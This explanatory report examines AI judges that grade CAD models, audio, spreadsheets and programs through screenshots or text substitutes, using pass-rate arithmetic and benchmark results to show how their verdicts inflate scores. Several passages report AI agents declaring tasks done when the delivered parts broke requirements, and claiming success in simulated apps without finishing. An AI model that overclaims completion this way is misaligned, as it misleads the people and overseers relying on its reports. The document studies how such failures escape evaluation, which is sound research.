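# When AI graders cannot open the work they grade: CAD models, audio, programs and other files

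## What does it mean for a grader to be unable to open the work?

AI developers increasingly use one AI system to grade another's work. The grader, known as an AI judge or "LLM-as-a-judge", is usually a large language model that receives a piece of work and returns a verdict. The practice developed around written answers, which a language model can read in full. AI systems now also produce spreadsheets, sound recordings, compiled programs and computer-aided design (CAD) models, and many judges cannot open, play, run or measure such files. They grade a substitute instead, such as a screenshot, a transcript or a description written by the system that made the file. In this report, the file is the artifact, the system that made it is the generator, and the substitute is a surface proxy.

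A user asks an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself, writing code and operating software) for a 3D model of a flange, a flat metal ring that bolts one pipe to another. The bolt holes must sit on a circle of a stated diameter. The agent writes and runs code that produces a solid ring with the right number of holes, then reports that the part is done. A judge reads that message, receives a rendered picture of the ring, and passes it. If the circle of holes is a few millimetres too wide, the flange will not fit its counterpart, but the judge cannot tell this from the message or the picture.

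In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) measured how often agents deliver parts like this. They gave four models 13 mechanical parts to build or modify from written specifications and checked every result with a CAD kernel, the software library that computes exact geometry. In a single pass, the agents declared the job done on 98% of 156 attempts, but only 64% of those declarations were true. On 14.1% of attempts, the agent declared the job done and delivered a valid, renderable solid that broke at least one requirement. The figures imply that nearly one in five of the valid parts declared done was wrong. No AI judge graded the parts. A careful look at a picture might expose some of the errors, but a judge that relied on the agent's message and a plausible render would pass all of these faulty parts.

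### What a judge receives

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as a function, verdict = J(x, C), where x is the work being graded and C is its context. The context usually includes the task and a rubric (a list of criteria), and sometimes a reference answer or a partial log of the generator's work. The verdict may be a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. Developers use verdicts to rank models, filter training data and provide rewards in reinforcement learning. In this basic form, the judge bases its verdict only on x and C. Some newer judges can gather more evidence, like the one in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which may open the task's input workbook and run code before it decides.

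AI judges receive very different inputs, so readers can't tell from the label "graded by an AI judge" in a results table what the judge saw. Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks, described in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), gives its judge the task prompt, a rubric averaging 71 criteria, the agent's final message and the finished files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a judge that sees only the agent's final reply, its saved report and the relevant facts about the run, without access to the agent's workspace or raw tool output. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), the judge receives the rubric, the results of some automatic checks and the artifact cut off at a byte limit, so it cannot see a fault beyond the cut. The judge in *CADSmith* (2026) receives the request, the code, exact kernel measurements and an image showing the part from three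 sides.

Files also change form before they reach the model. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) describes a fairly thorough conversion. Word documents become Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. Excel sheets become text that keeps each cell's position, value and formula. Each PowerPoint slide becomes extracted text, a description of its structure (including hidden slides and the order of animations) and a rendered image. The conversion needs all three because the image doesn't show speaker notes and the text doesn't capture layout.

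Simpler conversions lose more of the original file. Singh and colleagues point out that plain text extraction drops charts and formatting, while page images leave out a spreadsheet's formulas and can cut off wide sheets. In a page image, a budget total typed in by hand looks the same as one computed by a formula, though only the computed total updates when a figure above it changes.

The loss is greater still with CAD, because most of what makes a model correct is in the saved file. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows several AI-made CAD models that look like the triangular prism the task asked for. They failed checks on the saved files because of wrong geometry, wrong internal structure or a construction process that did not follow the instructions. An engineer who reopened such a file to change a dimension would quickly run into the fault.

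### Three different failures

A judge may fail to inspect an artifact because the file never reached it (missing file), because it lacks the software to open or measure the file (missing tool), or because it has the evidence but gives a verdict that does not follow from it (unused evidence). Each problem needs a different fix. A judge that receives the file still needs software to open it, and installing that software does not help if the judge then disregards the readings.

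On the hardest level of *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), there is no reference shape for comparison, and the grader does not receive the CAD file. A vision model sees eight rendered views of each CAD model and scores it from 0 to 10 on five questions about its features. To check the vision model, three annotators with engineering backgrounds rescored a subset from the same eight renders. Agreement between them can show that the vision model reads pictures much as engineers do, but it is not evidence about wall thickness or hole diameter, because neither the vision model nor the annotators measured them.

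A similar case in audio comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of professional computer work. In a sound-synthesis task, a vision model answers yes-or-no questions about a screenshot of the music software. It judges whether the screenshot shows a synthesizer or an arrangement with tracks, and whether the contents suggest that someone has worked on the project. The benchmark uses these questions to catch agents that never used the software, which is reasonable, but neither answer depends on how the result sounds.

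For software, the missing artifact is often the state in which a program or an agent leaves a system. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked language models to detect agents that falsely claimed success in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The judges could see the agent's sequence of calls to the apps. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored at best 0.537, even with a checklist pointing out that calls which only read data cannot complete a task that requires changing it. The judge lacked the final state of the apps and also made poor use of a clue it did have. In a related audit in *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second AI model reviewed suspicious passing scores and marked 143 of them as unsupported. According to the paper, judges often mistook plausible text for completed execution.

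*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real professional tasks, shows how missing tools limit a grader. Its automated grader examined the finished files in a container, an isolated computing environment. The container could run only Python, so OpenAI excluded three software tasks that needed other languages and outside components. It had libraries for reading sound files, but the grader had only limited speech-to-text and struggled with sounds other than voices. Missing fonts changed how some documents looked. In all, OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable, which is more honest than letting a grader score work it can't examine.

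A CAD file may open without trouble and still lack the information a grader needs to measure the part. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) runs its checks on the boundary representation, or B-rep, which describes a solid exactly by its faces, edges and vertices. A drilled hole in a B-rep has a cylindrical face that software can count and whose radius it can read. In a triangle mesh, a common format for 3D printing, the same hole is a ring of small flat facets. Software can still measure the mesh's volume and overall size, but a check for "exactly two cylindrical faces" becomes unreliable or meaningless. Specialist formats can also limit the checker to one machine. Sun and colleagues run their CAD and machining checks where the licensed software is installed because they cannot reasonably move it.

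Unused evidence is the hardest of the three to excuse. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a 72-billion-parameter language model graded Python answers from their text. About two thirds of one generator's answers were not valid Python and could not run, nearly always because of a stray or mismatched closing bracket. The grader approved 60.56% of these invalid answers, even though the fault was visible in the text. It was a 2024 model, and a current one might well do better.

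Giving the grader exact measurements does not rule out this failure either. Rodrigues and colleagues also tested a pipeline in which one model played planner, coder and checker. The checker received the kernel's measurements and had to compare them with the specification, but it still passed 4 wrong parts in 156 attempts. Ambiguity may account for some of the four, since 13 of the study's 31 undetected failures came from a single bracket whose specification allows two readings. An audio-language model (a language model that takes sound as input as well as text) would fail in a similar way if it received a recorded speech and graded only the words.

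"Modality gap" is a convenient name for the mismatch between the kinds of artifact a generator can make and the kinds its judge can inspect, but the term already has another meaning. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for a geometric property of models such as CLIP. These models turn each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it as a point in a shared space. The images land in one region and the texts in another, even when a caption describes its picture perfectly. Researchers still use the term that way, for example in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). This report does not use the embedding sense, which has no bearing on whether a judge can open a file.

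### What the errors do to a pass rate

Three quantities connect a judge's mistakes to the score that a developer publishes. The true pass rate q is the share of artifacts that meet the requirement on proper inspection. The sensitivity s is the share of good artifacts that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate f is the share of failing artifacts that it passes anyway. Good artifacts contribute s·q to the judge's passes and failing ones contribute f·(1−q), which gives

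reported pass rate = s·q + f·(1−q).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this relation in slightly different notation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the matching correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a generator succeeds 5% of the time, and its judge passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. Most people would call that a decent judge. Out of 1,000 artifacts, 50 are good and the judge passes 45 of them. The other 950 are bad and it passes 95. The reported pass rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and the difference of nine percentage points is the pass-rate inflation. Only about a third of the passed artifacts (45 of 140) are good.

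The same judge looks very different on easier work:

| True pass rate | Reported pass rate | Inflation (points) | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | +9.8 | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | +9 | 32% |
| 20% | 26% | +6 | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | −6 | 97% |

Inflation is worst when success is rare, because only failing artifacts can produce false passes and a weak generator makes many of them. As q falls towards zero, the reported rate falls only to f, so a generator that never succeeds still scores 10%. Wrongly rejecting good work lowers the reported rate, but a weak generator makes little good work to reject. The two errors cancel when q equals f/(f + 1 − s), which is 50% in this example, and above that point the judge understates the generator's success rate. Progress at low success rates is also hard to see, because a fivefold improvement from 1% to 5% raises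 the reported rate only from 10.8% to 14%.

Agents often score in that low range on new benchmarks for professional files. The best of seven agents on CADWorld completed 17.5% of the tasks, according to the benchmark's own checks on the saved files. The judge in the example would have scored that agent at 24%.

The same arithmetic applies to measured error rates. Singh and colleagues compared their judge, which can open files and run code, with human experts on rubric criteria. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed and failed 2.1% of those that they passed. Because the experts passed about two thirds of the criteria, these errors nearly cancelled, and the judge overstated the pass rate by only one point. If the true pass rate were 5%, the same error rates would produce a reported rate of nearly 12%. The judge wrongly failed some criteria because it read the code of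 interactive pages without running them, so poor access to an artifact can lower s as well as raise f.

Fetanat's judge is at the other end. If the only requirement is that the code be valid Python, then for the damaged generator q (the share of answers that meet the requirement) is 33.1%, s (the share of those that the judge passes) is 83.35%, and f (the share of the rest that it passes) is 60.56%. The formula gives a reported pass rate of 68%, about double the share of answers that Python could begin to run.

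A judge's f varies from task to task, depending on how the failing artifacts fail and whether the surface proxy shows it. A render shows that a hole is missing, for example, but may not show that one is misplaced. In the extreme case, good and bad artifacts produce the same proxy, so f equals s and no improvement to the judge can help it tell the artifacts apart.

If s and f are known, the formula can be rearranged to give the true value, q = (reported pass rate − f)/(s − f). In the worked example that is (14% − 10%)/80%, or 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that published work routinely skips this step and treats raw judge scores as model quality. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of s − f, so the correction is least reliable when s and f are close, which is when raw scores most need correcting.

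It also requires a calibration set, a sample of correctly labeled artifacts for estimating s and f. For a CAD model or a recording, those labels have to come from human graders or instruments that examined the file itself. Graders who see only the same eight renders as the judge will label a part with a hidden fault as good, and the corrected pass rate will still count it as a success.

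## Can a better judge make up for what it is not shown?

Replacing a judge that passes bad work with a stronger model can help if the fault is visible in what the judge receives, like the stray brackets in Fetanat's broken code. But no judge can tell a good artifact from a bad one if both yield the same surface proxy, because its input is then identical.

The general result behind this is the data-processing inequality of information theory. In plain words, no amount of processing can extract more information about a signal's origin than the signal carries. For a fixed task, let A be the artifact, Y whether it meets the requirement, Z the surface proxy that software makes from it, and V the judge's verdict. If the judge receives nothing about this artifact except Z, then

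I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; A).

The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. If every artifact produces the same proxy, I(Y; Z) is zero, so the verdict carries no information about quality. The inequality holds however V is produced from Z, including by longer reasoning or votes among many judges. It no longer applies once a judge opens the file, because the judge then has more than Z.

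A proxy can leave out most of the file and still be good enough. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a summary must be a sufficient statistic to lose nothing, meaning that the full data would add no information about the quantity of interest to someone who has the summary. The number of heads is sufficient for estimating a coin's unknown bias, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. Similarly, one accurate length measurement is sufficient to check that a bracket is 80 mm long. But even a thousand renders of the bracket's outside would be insufficient to check a requirement about its interior.

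*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to logs of what AI agents do. A log can settle a question of fact only if it records the relation that the answer depends on, such as who authorised an action or where a piece of data came from. The paper presents this only as a necessary condition.

### The lowest error any judge can reach

The inequality doesn't give an error rate, but a short argument does. Sort the artifacts into groups that share a proxy. For each proxy z, let g(z) be the share of all artifacts that are good and produce z, and let b(z) be the share that are bad and produce z. A judge that passes the whole group is wrong about b(z), and one that fails the whole group is wrong about g(z). A judge that passes members of the group at random, with probability p, is wrong about p·b(z) + (1 − p)·g(z), which always lies between those two values. The best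 it can do is the smaller of them, and adding these up over all proxies gives

lowest possible error = Σ min[g(z), b(z)].

Suppose that 100 brackets give identical renders, and that 70 are sound and 30 are hollow. A judge that sees only the render cannot tell them apart, so its lowest possible error rate is 30%, the smaller of the two shares. It reaches that rate by passing every bracket, and the developer then reports a pass rate of 100% when the true rate is 70%. A much stronger judge with the same render would still make at least 30 mistakes.

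The judge could get the total right by passing 70% of the brackets at random. On average, it would pass 21 hollow brackets and reject 21 sound ones, so it would make 42 mistakes. Statistical correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses, adjusts only the total and does not identify the hollow brackets. Here it could not correct even the total, because s and f are equal.

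Whether passing everything is the best policy also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If using a hollow bracket costs more than 7/3 times as much as throwing away a sound one, the cheapest policy is to reject all 100. The reported pass rate then drops from 100% to 0%, even though the judge has no new information about any bracket.

### Changing the evidence and changing the judge

Real judges may be so far above this minimum that a better model would still help more than better evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares the two directly. It keeps each judge's model and instructions fixed and varies only what the judge sees. All its tasks involve text, so the source material an answer should respect takes the place of the CAD file or recording.

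In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When shown the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The main comparison used 300 such answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators had marked the errors. Three judges read each answer with and without its source. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real errors that a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.

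| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The strongest judge did worse without the source (0.217) than the cheapest judge did with it (0.336). The judges also performed nearly the same until they were given the source, when clear differences appeared. On this test, then, most of the benefit of a stronger model depended on its having the source.

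A second test used 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. The three judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. Their prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, but their scores without the document differed by at most 0.022.

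Capability did help on one looser measure, which ignores false complaints. Without the source, the strongest judge found 79% of the marked errors, compared with about 61% for the other two. With the source, all three found more than 90%.

Missing evidence sometimes made these judges too harsh rather than too lenient. Without the source, they flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors. On a set of news summaries, one judge wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences, but only 31% when it was given the article. A judge that lacks the evidence falls back on a default, and these judges mostly defaulted to flagging errors. The bracket judge, by contrast, passes everything because most brackets are sound. Whether missing evidence raises or lowers a pass rate therefore depends on the judge's default as well as on the proxy.

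A judge given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, kept 98% of the recall (the share of errors found) that it had with the whole text. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the standard set in advance. This is a reason to expect that, for CAD, a few well-chosen measurements could give a judge much of the benefit of seeing the full file, but choosing them well requires knowing which requirements matter.

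Extra material could also make the judge less accurate. On the news summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article and fell to 0.618 when the judge also received a correct reference summary written by a person. Kumar and colleagues think that the judge treated accurate sentences as errors when the reference did not include them. On questions with a single right answer, however, the judge did better with only the reference (0.919) than with the source (0.852). A reference CAD model could plausibly help the judge with dimensions that the specification fixes but mislead it where the designer was free to choose.

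These results deserve some caution. The authors work at a company, Hosho, and kept their advance predictions in a private repository that outsiders could not check. Of the 81 predictions that they tested, 32 met their bar and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed, including every attempt to predict results for single items from information-theoretic quantities. The gap between judges with and without the source held up much better, across three judges and several benchmarks. Even so, the authors point out that three similar scores without the source show a plateau over a narrow range of judges and do not establish a limit. (They also let systems revise their answers on the advice of judges that lacked the source, often with bad results.)

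### When the evidence has gaps

A judge often receives only some of the evidence about an artifact. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied this with RFCs, the numbered documents that describe how the internet's protocols work. Newer RFCs often replace older ones, and the publisher's index records each replacement. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that wrongly cited the replaced document. They also wrote correct answers for comparison, including "decoys" that cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

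The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence saying that one document had replaced the other, so the judge had to infer it. In some conditions, the judge also received a line from a record of which documents were still in force. An error counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

With a correct record, each of four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many errors each judge caught on those 24 documents.

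| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled as unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. An ideal judge would never do worse with more evidence, because it could ignore the extra line. The formula for the lowest possible error behaves the same way, since more evidence splits the artifacts into smaller groups, which can lower the sum but never raise it. The judges still had the texts from which they had caught most of these errors, but in 75 of the 77 misses they raised no complaint at all.

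The wording "no replacement recorded" was true but did little to restore the catches. Calling the record unverified, or warning that it had gaps, worked well for three of the four judges but also brought back their mistakes on the decoys. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 48 decoys with the plain record but 8 with the warning, the same number as with the texts alone. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two against each other in each case.

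The reply format may partly explain why the judges did not report that the record and the texts disagreed. When Shah and colleagues added an option to do so, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 errors, but no other judge used it more than three times. Trusting an official-looking record is also defensible when nothing suggests that it has gaps. The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, but the two halves overlap and cover only 36 distinct replacements from one collection.

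Automatic checks on an artifact can leave similar gaps. If a report lists a dozen passed tests but omits wall thickness, a judge might overlook a thin wall that it would have noticed in a cross-section.

### What a strong judge can infer

One objection to the argument from identical proxies is that proxies are seldom exactly identical. A strong judge also knows a lot about how things go wrong, so it might infer a hidden defect from a faint visual cue or from general knowledge of the subject.

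A better judge can make fewer mistakes when the renders contain cues. Suppose that 40 of the 100 brackets show a slight irregularity in the shading of their renders. Of those 40, 25 are hollow and 15 are sound. Of the other 60, 5 are hollow and 55 are sound. The best policy is now to reject the 40 and pass the 60, which produces 15 + 5 = 20 mistakes. A judge too weak to notice the shading would still make 30 by passing all 100. But even a perfect reader of the renders would make 20, and would report a pass rate of 60% when 70% of the brackets are sound.

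The RFC judges appear to have relied on a cue of this kind, treating resemblance between two documents as evidence that one replaced the other. A replacement usually repeats much of its predecessor's title and abstract. With the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught all 33 errors where the two titles were nearly identical, but it also flagged 8 of the 33 matching decoys. Where the titles differed, no judge flagged a decoy, but Claude caught only 7 of the 15 errors and Gemma caught only 2. The cue works in this collection because of how people write RFCs. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, and a judge that relied on resemblance would then miss it.

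Background knowledge helps with some kinds of missing evidence. You et al. separate facts about the wider world, such as the current recommended dose of a drug, from the state that a particular run left behind, such as the contents of a workspace. A judge may have learned the first kind in training. In a pilot of the RFC study, Gemini saw only the citation and still correctly identified 11 of 24 replaced documents, presumably because RFCs are public and it had learned about some of them. But no judge can have learned the wall thickness of a part that an agent made a minute ago. It might know that this generator makes hollow brackets 30% of the time, but that doesn't help it tell which brackets in a batch are hollow.

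A judge's knowledge can also lead it to disregard the evidence it is shown. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to grade by the reference when it conflicted with their prior knowledge. The experiment covered only question answering, but a judge of CAD models could similarly favor a common hole spacing when the specification calls for an unusual one.

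How much a judge can infer depends on where the evidence of a defect is. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence was in the text under review and how much was outside it. Giving the judge the source lowered the share of errors it found by 10 points on average when all the evidence was in the text, and raised it by 21 points when all the evidence was outside. The pattern is somewhat weaker if two sets of translations, on which the source made the judge worse, are excluded. On one set of questions, a judge scored 0.790 when it saw only the answers, so it must have recognized many wrong answers from their wording or from general knowledge. On RAGTruth, by contrast, having the judge check an answer for internal contradictions lowered the share of errors found from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers did not contradict themselves. A bracket that is hollow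 when it should be solid is a similar error, because its exterior can still look flawless.

Without running a judge, a developer can test whether a surface proxy hides a defect such as a hollow interior. The developer makes a hollow copy of a solid part, produces the proxy for each part and compares the results. If the two proxies are identical, a better judge will not help with that defect, and the developer needs a different proxy, such as a cross-section or a measured volume. If they differ, a better judge may learn to use the difference, but the developer should repeat the test on each new generator, because the same difference may not appear in its parts.

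## How are professional files graded today, and how far off are the pass rates?

A developer can test a surface proxy against one known defect, such as a hollow interior, but a benchmark of professional work covers scores or hundreds of tasks in dozens of file formats, and its makers cannot foresee every way the work might fail. Benchmarks grade this work in quite different ways. OpenAI's *GDPval* offers an AI grader with software for reading files. Agents' Last Exam, by Sun and colleagues, and *AcademiClaw* rely heavily on code and ask AI judges narrower questions. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, pays people to open the files. In July 2026 its makers also tried an AI judge on work that people had already graded, and the judge's pass rate was more than twice that of the human graders.

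### What agreement with experts can tell

The main results in *GDPval* come from experts in the relevant occupation, who receive a request and two or more unlabeled pieces of work and rank them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI built an automated grader as a cheaper substitute. It runs on GPT-5 and, like the experts, compares an AI system's work with a professional's.

To measure how well the grader matches the experts, OpenAI turned each verdict into a number: 1 for preferring the AI system's work, 0 for preferring the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a tie and a preference have an agreement of 0.5. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

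The experts' own mistakes lower both figures and make the gap between them smaller. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and graders make mistakes independently, then two experts who each err at rate e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time, which gives an expert error rate of about 18%. The automated grader agrees with them 65.7% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 26%. These error rates are rough because real experts also differ in taste, but they suggest that the grader is further behind than the published five-point gap implies.

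The 65.7% agreement rate is also not enough to work out pass-rate inflation, because it doesn't show the direction of the grader's mistakes. The grader's overall score for an AI system could be as much as 34 points too high if every disagreement favored the system, or exactly right if the disagreements balanced out.

The grader's errors may favor OpenAI's models. It matched the experts less well on work by capable OpenAI models, and OpenAI connects this with earlier evidence that models often favor their own output. Agreement between the grader and the experts, and among the experts themselves, was highest on work by weaker models, because that work is easier to tell from a professional's. A grader tested mainly on weak work will therefore look more reliable than it is on strong work.

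The 65.7% agreement also leaves out the 12 of 220 tasks that OpenAI marked as ungradable. Besides the limits on programming languages, fonts and sound described earlier, the grader has no internet access, so it cannot grade a task that asks an agent to find and download music. OpenAI also excluded runs in which the grader crashed or returned no valid score, so the published figure covers only files that the grader could handle.

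It had suitable software for many of those files, including CadQuery for CAD and Librosa for analyzing sound, but a model may not use the software it has. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 agents visually inspected their own output in only 15% of cases. After a new prompt told them to check it, the share rose to 97%.

*AcademiClaw*, a set of 80 tasks from university students' coursework and projects, instead uses correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It compared four candidate judges with experts on 25 outputs and chose GPT-5.2, whose scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' scores, over a more expensive model that reached 0.93. A judge that scored every output ten points higher than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation with them.

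Such an error matters here because a task counts as passed when it scores at least 75 out of 100. MiniMax M2.7, the weakest of the six models tested, passed 37.5% of the tasks at that threshold and would have passed 23.8% at a threshold of 80. If every score were five points too high, its reported pass rate would be more than one and a half times the true rate. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, would drop from 55% to 46.2%. Many of the points come from code rather than the judge, so an error by the judge would usually change the total by less. But a judge can have an excellent correlation and still be badly wrong about pass rates.

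### Replacing the judge's opinion with checks

Sun and colleagues try to keep AI judges out of grading. They reject any proposed task whose only test is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, partly because that question is too loose to separate correct work from nearly correct work. Judge models also change between releases, which could silently reorder the agents on a leaderboard, whereas code gives the same verdict every time it is rerun. In the released part of their benchmark, 93.2% of the task designs use code for grading and 6.8% use an AI judge.

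In one machining task, code computes a score that could not be worked out from a picture of the finished part. The agent has to produce toolpaths, the movements by which a machine cuts the part out of a block of metal. The checker loads them into PowerMill, professional machining software, and gives a score of zero if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part. Otherwise it simulates the cutting and compares 10,000 points on the resulting surface with a hidden reference part. The share of points within 0.3 mm of the reference makes up 70% of the score, and the share within 2 mm makes up the rest.

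Where no such check exists, the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code combines the answers. In a task about rebuilding a video game, one question asks whether an orange, sun-like circle appears in the top-left corner of the window, an icon that identifies the software the agent had to use. Many of these questions are gates, meaning a "no" sets the whole score to zero. One example is a question about the screenshot in the sound-synthesis task described earlier.

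The screenshot has a more limited role in a second music task. The agent receives an orchestral recording and must write it out as a printed score and as a MIDI file, which stores a piece's notes and instruments instead of its sound. It must also supply a screenshot of the finished score open in the notation software, as evidence that it used the software. The agent gets zero if any of the three is missing. Otherwise, the checker compares the MIDI file with a hidden reference. Pitch and rhythm each count for 30% of the grade, dynamics for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the page layout for 10% each.

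Gates can also produce low grades for work of some value. In one run of the transcription task, Claude Opus 4.7 exported a MIDI file, but the grader could not confirm the printed score or the screenshot, so the agent received zero before the checker compared any notes. The zero is fair because the brief asked for all three files, but it doesn't measure how well the agent transcribed the music.

This strictness also limits what the benchmark can cover. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "design a role-playing game with monsters" because it has no objective target, but they accept tasks that involve reproducing an existing game. Their pass rates are easier to trust partly because they chose tasks that code could check.

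*AcademiClaw* uses both code and AI judges to grade a single task. One task is to build an interactive black hole that runs in a web browser. Of the 100 points, 75 depend on the delivered files, the code's structure, an AI judge's reading of the physics in the code, and a test of whether the controls work. A vision model awards the other 25 by comparing screenshots of the running page with reference images. MiniMax M2.7 earned 54 of the first 75 points and none of the last 25, while GPT-5.4 earned 52 and 2. Neither page displayed a recognizable black hole, even though both models' code passed most of the other checks.

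The screenshot is better evidence than the source code for the black-hole page, because its user wants to see something on the screen. The reverse is true of the flange with misplaced bolt holes, because a flange needs to fit. The right proxy depends on the requirement, so a judge that reads only source code can be as poorly informed as one that sees only a render.

AcademiClaw's byte limit can hide faults from the judge, but it could also lower scores, because a good report cut off mid-sentence may look unfinished.

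### People who open the files

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, music and data analysis, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable, which is everything handed over for the project. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Their graders now answer one broad question instead of many narrow ones: would a reasonable client accept the AI system's deliverable as the commissioned work, given what the professional delivered? The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

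The graders use a web-based viewer that can display dozens of formats, including several kinds of CAD file, layered images, audio and video. The Index avoids a modality gap partly because the researchers had to leave out work that the viewer could not show, such as desktop applications. They also told the agents which formats the viewer supported.

Three graders assess each deliverable and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between graders, compared with 70.8% among OpenAI's experts, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every deliverable fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the deliverables without looking at them would agree about 94% of the time.

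The researchers' own rechecks are stronger evidence. They examined every deliverable that the graders had passed, to remove false passes. To look for wrong rejections, two of them regraded work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none, so the rate of wrong rejections is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence. That bound is loose, given that the best agent at the benchmark's release passed 2.5% of the projects, but it helps in judging the automated test below.

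Grading took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because graders could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw, and such flaws were easy to find in 2025. In a review of about 400 evaluations, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected that as the work improved, grading would take longer and graders would agree less.

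### An automated judge on the same projects

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the researchers later tried to automate it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, describes the attempt. The judge was an agent running on a frontier model. It was supposed to open the AI system's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspect both as a client would, and decide whether the client would accept the AI system's work.

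The Center calibrated the judge on work by four older systems: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had passed 3.3% of their deliverables overall. The Center set one threshold for all projects so that the judge would pass about the same share. It then used the judge, with that threshold, to grade two newer models whose work was not part of the calibration.

The table compares the judge with the human graders. The counts follow from the published percentages and the 240 projects, and the last column follows from the pass-rate formula.

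| Generator | Passed by human graders | Passed by the judge | Judge's false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% | at most about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | at least 12.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | at least 11.4% |

The Center published only totals, but the formula still gives a minimum for the false-pass rate f. If the human verdicts are correct and the judge passed all 15 of GPT-5.5's good deliverables (s = 100%), then 17.9% = 6.25% + f × 93.75%, and f is 12.4%. If the judge failed some of the good ones, it must have passed more bad ones to reach 43 passes, so f would be higher.

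For the older systems, f is highest if the judge rejected all their good work, which would make all its passes false. Even then, f would be only about 3%. The judge therefore passed failing work from the newer models at roughly four times that rate or more. At most 15 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables it passed (35%) were acceptable.

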